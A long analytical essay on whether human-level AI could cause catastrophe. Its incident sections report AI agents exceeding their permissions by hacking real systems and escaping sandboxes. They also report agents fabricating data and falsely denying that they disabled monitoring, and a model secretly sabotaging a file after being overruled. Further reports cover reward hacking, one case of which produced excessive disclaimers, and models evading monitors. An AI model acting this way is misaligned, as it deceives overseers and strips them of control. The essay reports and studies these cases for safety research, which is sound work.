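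Defenders have begun to use AI in this way. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's science ministry (DSIT) and cyber security agency (NCSC), describes work on using the most capable models to protect government systems. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting important infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Whether or not that is realistic, the same protections should work better against human-level machines. They would also help against both rogue AIs and people using obedient ones.

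A high rate of failure is reassuring only if people learn from the failures. Suppose each attempt at a takeover has a 2% chance of success, and people do nothing to improve their defences after it fails. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If people halved the chance of success after every failure, the total chance over any number of attempts would stay below 4%. Real attempts wouldn't have such neat probabilities, but the difference shows why it matters whether people investigate and respond to failures. An early failure that killed very few people might be their best warning.

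A small lead would also matter less if people had already given machines control of armies. Cotra thinks AI systems could trivially take over the world once every country relied on a fully automated military. In her forecast, the machines are far more capable than people by then, but superhuman ability may not be necessary. Army officers of ordinary intelligence have overthrown many governments, because they commanded the soldiers and the government didn't have enough others to stop them. Human soldiers may refuse their officers' orders to fire on fellow citizens, but an army of robots might not refuse if machines controlled its software.

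## Could human-level machines cause a catastrophe without taking over?

Premise 5 could be true even if human-level machines could never overpower humanity, because they might still do catastrophic harm. An attacker that only destroys things doesn't have to govern anyone afterwards, or even survive. If a machine killed most of humanity and wrecked its own servers in the process, that would be a catastrophe even though the machine hadn't taken over the world.

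### Crucial capabilities

Sotala says the usual argument for AI risk is that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligent AI could take over the world. He thinks the argument doesn't need superintelligence. People worry about superintelligence because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires, so they should worry just as much about an AI with only those abilities, which he calls crucial capabilities. He concentrates on three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

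An AI with a crucial capability might be worse than a person at almost everything else. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and full superintelligence. In 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, while models of the same generation still couldn't take over the routine work of Epoch AI's staff, which supports his argument.

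The level of skill at which a capability becomes crucial depends on other people's defences. An AI that can design a virus is less dangerous in a world that can produce a vaccine within weeks than in one that needs a year. Machines that never improved could therefore become more dangerous if defences decayed.

In Sotala's example, someone of ordinary intelligence could start a world war, but only with access to a nuclear arsenal. The abilities he lists could help a machine get that access by persuading an official to grant it or by breaking into a system. Biological weapons also require far less equipment than nuclear ones.

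A machine could lose a conflict with humans and still kill ten million people. To cause a catastrophe, it therefore needs only a major strategic advantage, which is much easier to achieve than a decisive one. The machines in Karnofsky's scenario had to build a secure base and outlast every army, whereas a machine with a major strategic advantage only has to do its damage before people can stop it.

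### Why an AI might attack with little hope of winning

Karnofsky expects hostile machines to wait until they are likely to win. Sotala explains why some might act much earlier. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world with enough preparation time. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to act first.

For example, an AI might have a 5% chance of success today. With another year of preparation, its chance would rise to 40%, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will act during that year and ruin its plans. If it waits, its overall chance is only

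0.1 × 0.4 = 4%,

so it does slightly better by attacking now, although it will almost certainly fail.

Sotala builds on this reasoning in a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many developers create AIs that don't share human values and aren't enormously capable. Each AI suspects that a stronger one exists elsewhere, so it acts against people despite poor odds of success. Some of these AIs have crucial capabilities and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI in this scenario might only want more freedom to act, or a position from which it could stop a rival's takeover, rather than control of the world.

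A failed takeover that kills many people is a scenario that fits human-level machines well, since their small lead over people makes failure likely. They wouldn't need to become more capable, and even an AI below the human level in most respects could play a part if it were good enough at hacking or biology. But a failed takeover wouldn't necessarily kill many people. An AI with poor odds might copy itself to a rented server and hide until somebody found it. It might also do better by confessing and asking for something in return, if it had reason to think people would keep their promises.

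### Harm, catastrophe and extinction

In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort cases in which people lose control of an AI into three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop.

- **Deviation** causes limited harm that people can easily stop. In one real case, a coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything.
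- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. In a fictional example, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** causes the greatest possible harm, and the harm is permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

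The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took this figure from the threshold at which the American government treats a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. Bounded loss of control therefore includes both a $2 billion computer failure that kills nobody, which is serious harm but not a catastrophe by Sotala's definition, and a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. Only strict loss of control corresponds to an existential catastrophe.

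Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, while the other eight were bounded and included engineered pandemics, a large war and attacks on infrastructure. These counts reflect what writers have imagined in detail, which may be quite different from what is likely to happen.

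Their measure leaves out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. A peaceful and permanent loss of human control over the future might cost very little money, at least at first, but it would still be an existential catastrophe.

### Misuse

A machine that does exactly what it is asked can also help to cause a catastrophe, if someone misuses its skills. Building Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years of planning, detailed intelligence and a team of experts, which few groups other than governments could have assembled. Human-level machines could do much of this work for anyone who could afford to run them and get round their safeguards.

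Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. That is about 800 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skills, and murderous people are no more or less likely to have them than anyone else, the expected number of people with both the wish and the skills is

800 ÷ 10,000 = 0.08,

so there is probably nobody. If machines supplied the skills to everyone, there would be 800. The numbers are invented, but they show how an increase in skilled labour could create a danger even if people became no more violent.

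Attackers need more than skill, however. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its 1993 anthrax attack on Tokyo failed because it used a harmless strain. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have. A good adviser could have pointed out some of the cult's mistakes, but an adviser on a computer can't culture bacteria or buy equipment without attracting attention.

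It is uncertain how much this physical work still protects people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remains hard to assess how much material barriers hold attackers back. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards are evidence that the developers were really concerned, but they don't show that the models could give novices this help.

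Cyberattacks have fewer physical obstacles. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with governments already use AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software before anyone attacks it, so it isn't clear which side will benefit more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that cyberattacks and fraud have led to frequent incidents, but biological misuse has not yet done so.

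For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Those who rated AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks gave an average probability of 21% that these would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

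These estimates use a much lower threshold than Sotala's. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. They mention forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, which produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. They also warn that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated to how often such events happen.

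People can misuse machines well below human level, because a tool that does one difficult part of a harmful task may be enough for someone who can do the rest. Human-level machines would make such misuse possible for people with fewer skills. The machines would not have to improve beyond human level, nor would they need harmful goals, since an obedient machine is easiest to misuse.

### Many small disruptions

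A catastrophe might also build up from many smaller disruptions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with the usual picture of a sudden, decisive event. In her account, the disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains this by treating the world as a network of connected systems. A failure in one part can overload others, as when the loss of one power station overloads the rest of a grid. When those parts fail too, they put still more strain on the remaining ones. Past a certain point, even a small disturbance can bring down the whole network.

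She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of propaganda have left them too distrustful to help restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems without the others.

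Much of this requires less than human-level ability. AI can already fake a video or watch a crowd, and computers traded shares long before they could hold a conversation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence of the AI in such cases as "variable". Human-level machines would make some of the disruptions worse, especially the loss of jobs, but the scenario doesn't depend on them. The existence of human intelligence therefore adds little support to this reason for worrying about AI.

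A sceptic could add that the story has little to do with AI either. Propaganda, surveillance and financial crashes are all older than AI, and human institutions are responsible for much of what goes wrong in 2040. For example, a basic income might have helped people who lost their jobs, but political obstacles and companies' resistance to taxes prevent it from working. AI could still make such a disaster more likely without being its only cause. But to know how much of the risk to attribute to AI, we would have to compare this world with a similar one that had less AI, which Kasirzadeh doesn't do. Her scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is.

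### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route to existential catastrophe in which no machine has to attack anyone or seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human workers.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If machines did the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

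Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue. Such governments can be less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. A government with automated police would also have less to fear from a revolt.

Competition could produce this outcome without anyone intending it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper machines can undercut one that doesn't, and a country that refuses to automate its army may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to protect people can also leave them vulnerable in another way. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

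Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over the direction of the economy or government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. They argue that this could lead to human extinction, and that even if people lived comfortably, humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct its own resources.

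Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario begins in much the same way. Companies and governments hand over functions to AIs until the AIs make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but the arrangement is profitable and too much depends on it. An AI might officially only give advice, but if its advice has never been wrong, no manager will want to risk their job by ignoring it. Sotala's AIs end up with a major strategic advantage that they could later use against people. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI kept following its instructions.

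This route requires more ability than misuse or accumulation. Machines would have to compete with people in nearly all intellectual work, which is roughly what human-level AI means, but they wouldn't have to be better at it. If a machine can do an accountant's job for a dollar an hour, employers have little reason to pay a human accountant more than that. To replace plumbers and nurses too, companies would need capable robots, which could take much longer to arrive. Some of the paper's more extreme possibilities, such as a culture that people can't understand at all, seem to require superintelligence, although a legal code could become impossible to follow just by being too long.

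The comparison with oil also has exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Laws and habits can protect people for a long time after a government stops needing all their taxes. But Norway still relies on Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

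In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition as each problem makes the others worse. Real people who lose their jobs or their influence organise, strike and elect different governments. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it.

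Jedlička is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth, but he doesn't conclude that people would be safe. He suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before such AI exists, much as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Resistance might stop people from losing control, or it might add another disruption of the kind Kasirzadeh describes.

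### Would the world recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, so a collapse in one region could spread everywhere. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one place and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

The pandemic is good evidence that disasters can spread quickly, but it is also evidence that the world can recover from them. Most estimates of excess deaths put its toll well above ten million, which makes it a catastrophe by Sotala's definition, yet no major country collapsed. Connections between countries also helped scientists share the virus's genetic sequence and companies supply vaccines. This weakens the case that a catastrophe would become existential, but it doesn't weaken premise 5, which requires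 only that machines could do catastrophic harm, whether or not the world recovered.

Sotala gives a different reason why a recoverable catastrophe could endanger humanity's future. Such a catastrophe could contribute to what he, following Bostrom and colleagues, calls global turbulence, in which institutions are under strain and governments find it harder to cooperate and plan ahead. If another AI project then went out of control, people would be less able to contain it, and it could do more damage than in a stable world.

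One catastrophe has worsened another without AI. The First World War helped the 1918 influenza spread because armies crowded soldiers into camps and ships, and the disease killed more people than the fighting did. Humanity recovered from both, so even two linked catastrophes can fall far short of extinction.

A catastrophe can also make people more careful. If governments could clearly trace a catastrophe to AI, they might restrict the technology and make another less likely. But if the cause remained in dispute, they might blame one another and build more AI weapons.

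## Would human-level machines pursue harmful goals?

Premise 6 is that some human-level machines would pursue catastrophic ends, or people would use them to do so, and that safeguards would not prevent this. People could misuse even an obedient machine, but it is harder to settle whether machines would have harmful goals of their own. A machine is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its makers or users intend, and alignment is the effort to prevent such conflicts.

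The human brain shows what a physical system can do, but it isn't direct evidence of what goals a machine with the same abilities would have. Equally intelligent people have become nurses and poisoners, so human-level intelligence is compatible with both kind and terrible goals.

Many writers use people as evidence about machines' goals, but they reach opposite conclusions. Pessimists point out that people don't pursue what evolution selected for, and infer that machines may not pursue what developers train them to pursue. Optimists reply that most people care about others, so general intelligence can come with ordinary decency.

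### The analogy with evolution

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, but people use contraception and often have fewer children than they could because they prefer a career or a quiet life. Krakovna observes that people understand this "goal" of evolution without adopting it. They also satisfy their inherited urges in ways that don't help their genes, for example by eating sugar. She infers that even an AI with a perfect understanding of human values wouldn't necessarily adopt them.

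The comparison has some force because developers also train models partly by selection. They score a model's outputs and adjust it to produce more of the kind that score well. A goal of doing honest work would lead to good scores, but so would a goal of pleasing whoever gives the scores. The difference might show only after training, when nobody is scoring the outputs.

Some people reply that evolution did rather well. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are on course to become the most successful species ever by evolution's own measure. It adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that ancient civilisations knew various other methods of contraception. People have therefore multiplied despite having long had ways to limit births. But since reliable contraception became cheap, birth rates in many countries have fallen below the level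 that keeps a population stable. This is what we would expect if people never shared evolution's "goal" and only recently gained an easy way to pursue their own goals instead.

A better reply is that evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution selects genes, which influence how a child's brain learns, and the child then forms values from experience. Developers, by contrast, adjust the model itself and choose what it learns from. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't favour those who cared about it, whereas a language model has processed a lot of writing about honesty and cruelty before its developers start to reward one and penalise the other.

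The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes a related analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He denies that evolution is evidence that an AI's abilities will surge during training. Some writers expect such a surge because human abilities grew much faster once people could learn and share discoveries than evolution could have improved them directly.

These objections still leave one case in which evolution selected for one thing and produced creatures that want other things. Just as the brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, this case shows that such misalignment is possible, but a single case from a process this different can't show that it is likely.

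### The analogy with human kindness

The hopeful analogy is with people, who deceive and harm one another much less than they could. Some, such as vegans who give up meat for the sake of animals, also care about creatures far weaker than themselves. A general intelligence that cares about weaker beings is therefore possible, and something in human genes and upbringing must produce that care. Engineers might be able to use whatever this is without repeating evolution.

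Human kindness is uneven, however. Most people care a great deal about a few others, much less about strangers, and sometimes not at all about enemies. Kindness may also depend on people having roughly equal power. Absolute rulers have often treated their subjects badly, and most people treat farm animals worse than they treat each other. A population of machines that outnumbered people wouldn't be their equal in power.

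Nobody understands the mechanism well enough to copy it, either. A language model begins without the preparation for social life that evolution gives babies. Developers can reward considerate behaviour, but they can't yet tell whether this produces concern for people or a good imitation of it. An imitation would make premise 6 false if it never failed, but it might fail in the unusual situations where it mattered most.

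This analogy has the same weakness as the pessimistic one. The existence of kind people proves that a kind intelligence is possible, but not that developers will know how to make one.

### Krakovna's reasons for concern

Krakovna's reasons to expect trouble rely less on comparisons with people. She argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems would by default try to preserve themselves, acquire resources and keep their objectives unchanged, whatever those objectives were. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because they are useful for achieving almost any end. For example, a machine that books train tickets can't book any if someone switches it off, and it could book more if it had more computers. It could cause harm this way without hating anyone, just as people routinely destroy animals' habitats because they want the timber or the land.

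A machine wouldn't have to be superhuman to recognize instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any other goal. People of ordinary intelligence know that money and good health will help them do almost anything. But human behavior also suggests that these incentives have limits. Nearly everyone could use more money, but very few people rob banks, because they have consciences, fear prison or have other priorities. The argument about instrumental goals shows that a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, but not that this reason would outweigh all others.

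Her next concern is that people may state an objective badly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. In an experiment by Bird and Layzell, a genetic algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. Krakovna also cites Stuart Russell's argument that if an objective leaves out something people care about, a system optimising that objective is likely to push the missing thing to an extreme. A self-driving car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible would ignore speed limits and pedestrians.

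Modern training has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an attempt to reward honesty while training a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model learned to earn the reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic noticed this and other signs of cheating, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward without doing the work the reward was supposed to encourage.

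### Would the machines have goals of the dangerous kind?

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, examines this reasoning in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She writes about superhuman machines, but most of what she says about goals applies at least as well to human-level ones.

She points out that people use "goal-directed" in several senses. In the most dangerous sense, a system is a utility maximiser, always doing whatever leads to the best outcome by some fixed measure. Such a system would have a reason to control almost everything. Suppose one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Both could have what they want, since everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will end up fighting over energy.

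No real system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations would take too long, but some systems come closer than others. An ordinary thermostat is far from being one. Grace imagines a thermostat that also opens the windows, which is somewhat closer, and one that funds research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which is much closer. A machine could be very useful without being close to a utility maximiser. For example, it might tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules for what to do in each situation, and never look for a new way to make the house tidier.

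Some theorists expect machines to develop more consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones lead to losses and so give a machine a reason to correct them. Grace doubts that the corrections would reliably work. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

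Grace also expects customers to prefer machines with limited goals. Employers often choose people who predictably follow rules over people who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. If machines that pursue goals too single-mindedly cause trouble, companies will have a reason to buy less single-minded ones. She accepts that they would probably still buy machines more goal-directed than is best for society, because some of the harm would fall on others.

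A machine needs long-term goals before it has much reason to take over the world. For example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game raising money for better chess training. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so Grace thinks there may be little demand for machines that plan that far ahead.

Her argument about demand looks weaker now than it did in 2022. She imagined that most demand would be for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. Companies have since worked hard to build agents that pursue an objective through many steps and look for ways around obstacles. Her point about time is still reasonable, because an agent's task usually ends within days. But short-term goals protect people mainly from long-term schemes, and a machine that will do anything to meet a deadline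 could still cause a disaster before then.

### How close to human values is close enough?

Grace's other main objection is that a machine's values needn't match ours exactly. People's values also differ, even after long reflection, and most of us don't consider it a catastrophe when someone with slightly different values has power. A wider range of values is tolerable when incentives keep behaviour acceptable. Most evil people do nothing too terrible most of the time, because doing so isn't in their interests. Grace thinks this range is probably narrower for more capable creatures. If so, it should be wider for human-level machines than for superintelligent ones, since laws, rivals and the risk of failure would restrain human-level machines more.

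Pessimists sometimes answer that human value is fragile. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if a machine had all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might create a future that repeated one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. But image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a programmer writing down human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom, but machines that learn from examples make different mistakes.

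This is a good objection to the original argument, but it is easier to check whether a machine has learned what faces look like than whether it has learned the right goal. Anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose. A machine's goals matter most in situations its developers never tested, and a machine that understood the tests could behave well only until it passed them. Grace acknowledges this possibility and says such a machine could have just about any values.

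### What AI agents did in 2026

AI companies now publish cases in which their models did things nobody wanted, which is more direct evidence than either analogy. By 16 October 2026, Fortune had counted 19 cases published by OpenAI, most of them from May or June. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six to appear under OpenAI's new reporting system. Agents invented financial data, made up a source when asked for one, and used a software store as a message board to ask each other for help. In one training run, a model wrote notes telling its future self to ignore its normal limits and "feel no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times. Another model wrote notes advising itself to conceal mistakes.

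Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got round restrictions on data that required a fee or a special key. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects.

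It considers several earlier incidents more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

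The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately connected the model to the internet. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model at one point submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The attempt caused no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%.

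These two sets of tests suggest very different rates of misbehaviour. Anthropic searched 481 million records and found only the four cases of that severity, or one in 120 million. But most of those records probably gave the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone, while the institute's test gave it both. The 21% figure would be just as misleading if applied to ordinary use, because it comes from a hard hacking task with the usual safeguards switched off.

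### Hostility, recklessness or persistence?

Most of these cases look like excessive persistence. The agents were trying to finish an assigned task and treated a restriction as an obstacle to get round. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were gathering money or computers for a later attack. Anthropic had reached a similar view of Claude Mythos Preview. It didn't believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

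Anthropic attributes the hacking incidents to recklessness and motivated reasoning. The models were willing to do harm to solve a narrow problem, and may have interpreted signs that the internet was real in a way that let them keep believing it was simulated. The company also blames the tests, which gave the models false information.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined the second explanation by recreating the institute's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. These results support Krakovna's claim that a machine can understand what people value without acting on it, and they make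 an innocent misunderstanding less plausible as a full explanation.

Flaws in training may be part of the cause. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models behaved as badly in the hacking simulations. The experiment is much better evidence than the analogy with evolution, because it shows a modern AI learning to pursue high scores at the expense of what the scores were for. It also suggests finding and repairing the faulty tasks as a remedy.

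Persistence doesn't explain everything, since a note about not being subservient doesn't obviously help with any task. Still, 27 notes in a long training run don't prove that the model had a settled aim. In October, OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

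The clearest signs of a model acting on its own motives come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to remove a model's internal representations of its own states. In the story, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to the experiment, and its manager had overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros so that the procedure would have no effect, then reported success. Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

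Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so we can't infer from the result how often such sabotage happens in real work. The result does show that a current model can understand an instruction, disagree with it and secretly work against it. The apparent motive was concern for another AI system, which complicates the hopeful analogy with human kindness, because a machine may deceive its users to help others it cares about.

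Together, the published cases show recklessness and excessive persistence much more clearly than hostility. This is reassuring about a coordinated takeover, which would require a lasting common aim, but less so about other catastrophes. A human-level machine with access to a power grid could do enormous damage while trying to finish an ordinary job, even if it intended no harm. OpenAI's reporting is voluntary, so the published cases may not be the worst.

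### Is alignment easier at human level?

AlexMennen gives two reasons to expect alignment to be easier without an intelligence explosion. People are more likely to be able to monitor the machine and intervene if it goes wrong. A less powerful machine is also less able to exploit differences between the goals its makers stated and the goals they intended.

He also gives a reason on the other side. An AI that avoids building a successor for fear that it would have different preferences probably lacks an explicit description of its own preferences. Such an AI is probably also harder for people to align. Today's language models lack such a description, since no one writes their preferences in code.

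His second reason holds when human-level machines are compared with superintelligence, but it doesn't make the problem easy. Models that are below human level in many kinds of work already find gaps between what developers want and what they reward. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them, and flagged more than 10% for reward hacking and other faults. It had been producing tasks faster than it could vet them. A large population of human-level machines would find more such gaps than one machine could.

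The first reason depends on people being able to see what the machine is doing, which is becoming harder. Developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

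The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

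In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure leaves out refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about

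0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Since the models were following instructions, the test measured their skill at avoiding a monitor and not their wish to do so.

These results weaken AlexMennen's first reason but don't refute it. Employers can't read their employees' thoughts either, and they manage by checking the work. People could do the same with human-level machines, whose work they could still understand. But employers can also rely on most employees being fairly decent, and whether human-level machines would be decent is in doubt. Krakovna adds that governments and other institutions respond slowly to change, so they might fail to keep up even if machines took years to reach human level.

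Developers can still correct some faults quickly. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

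The fall from 39% to 3.1% is the kind of correction AlexMennen had in mind, if the model behaves the same way outside tests. Anthropic says behavior outside tests has become harder to predict, because Mythos 5.2 is more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's own tests, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

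## How much does possibility add to the probability of catastrophe?

It is physically possible for a fair coin to land heads 100 times in a row, but the probability is less than one in 10³⁰. Likewise, we can't tell from the physical possibility of human-level machines whether a catastrophe from them is as unlikely as that or as likely as heads on a single toss.

Grace makes a similar point about the argument that machines will become more goal-directed. Customer demand may push developers in that direction, but we can't tell whether the push is strong enough to cause a disaster without investigating how strong it is and how goal-directed machines would have to be to cause one.

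### What certainty about one step changes

Suppose someone gives a 50% probability that people can build human-level machines, and a 10% probability that such machines would cause a catastrophe if people could build them. She should then give a catastrophe of this kind a probability of

0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

If she becomes certain that people can build the machines, her estimate rises to 10%. If she had already been 90% sure, it would rise only from 9% to 10%. Certainty about one step cannot raise the probability of catastrophe above the probability of the remaining steps.

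An existence proof matters most to people who doubted that something was possible. Few people in the debate about AI risk doubt that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, so the existence of the human brain shouldn't change most of their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by much.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split this route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability. The systems he considered make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

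The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate the probability of each of the same steps. Carlsmith published their answers, last updated in May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have come true.

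| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
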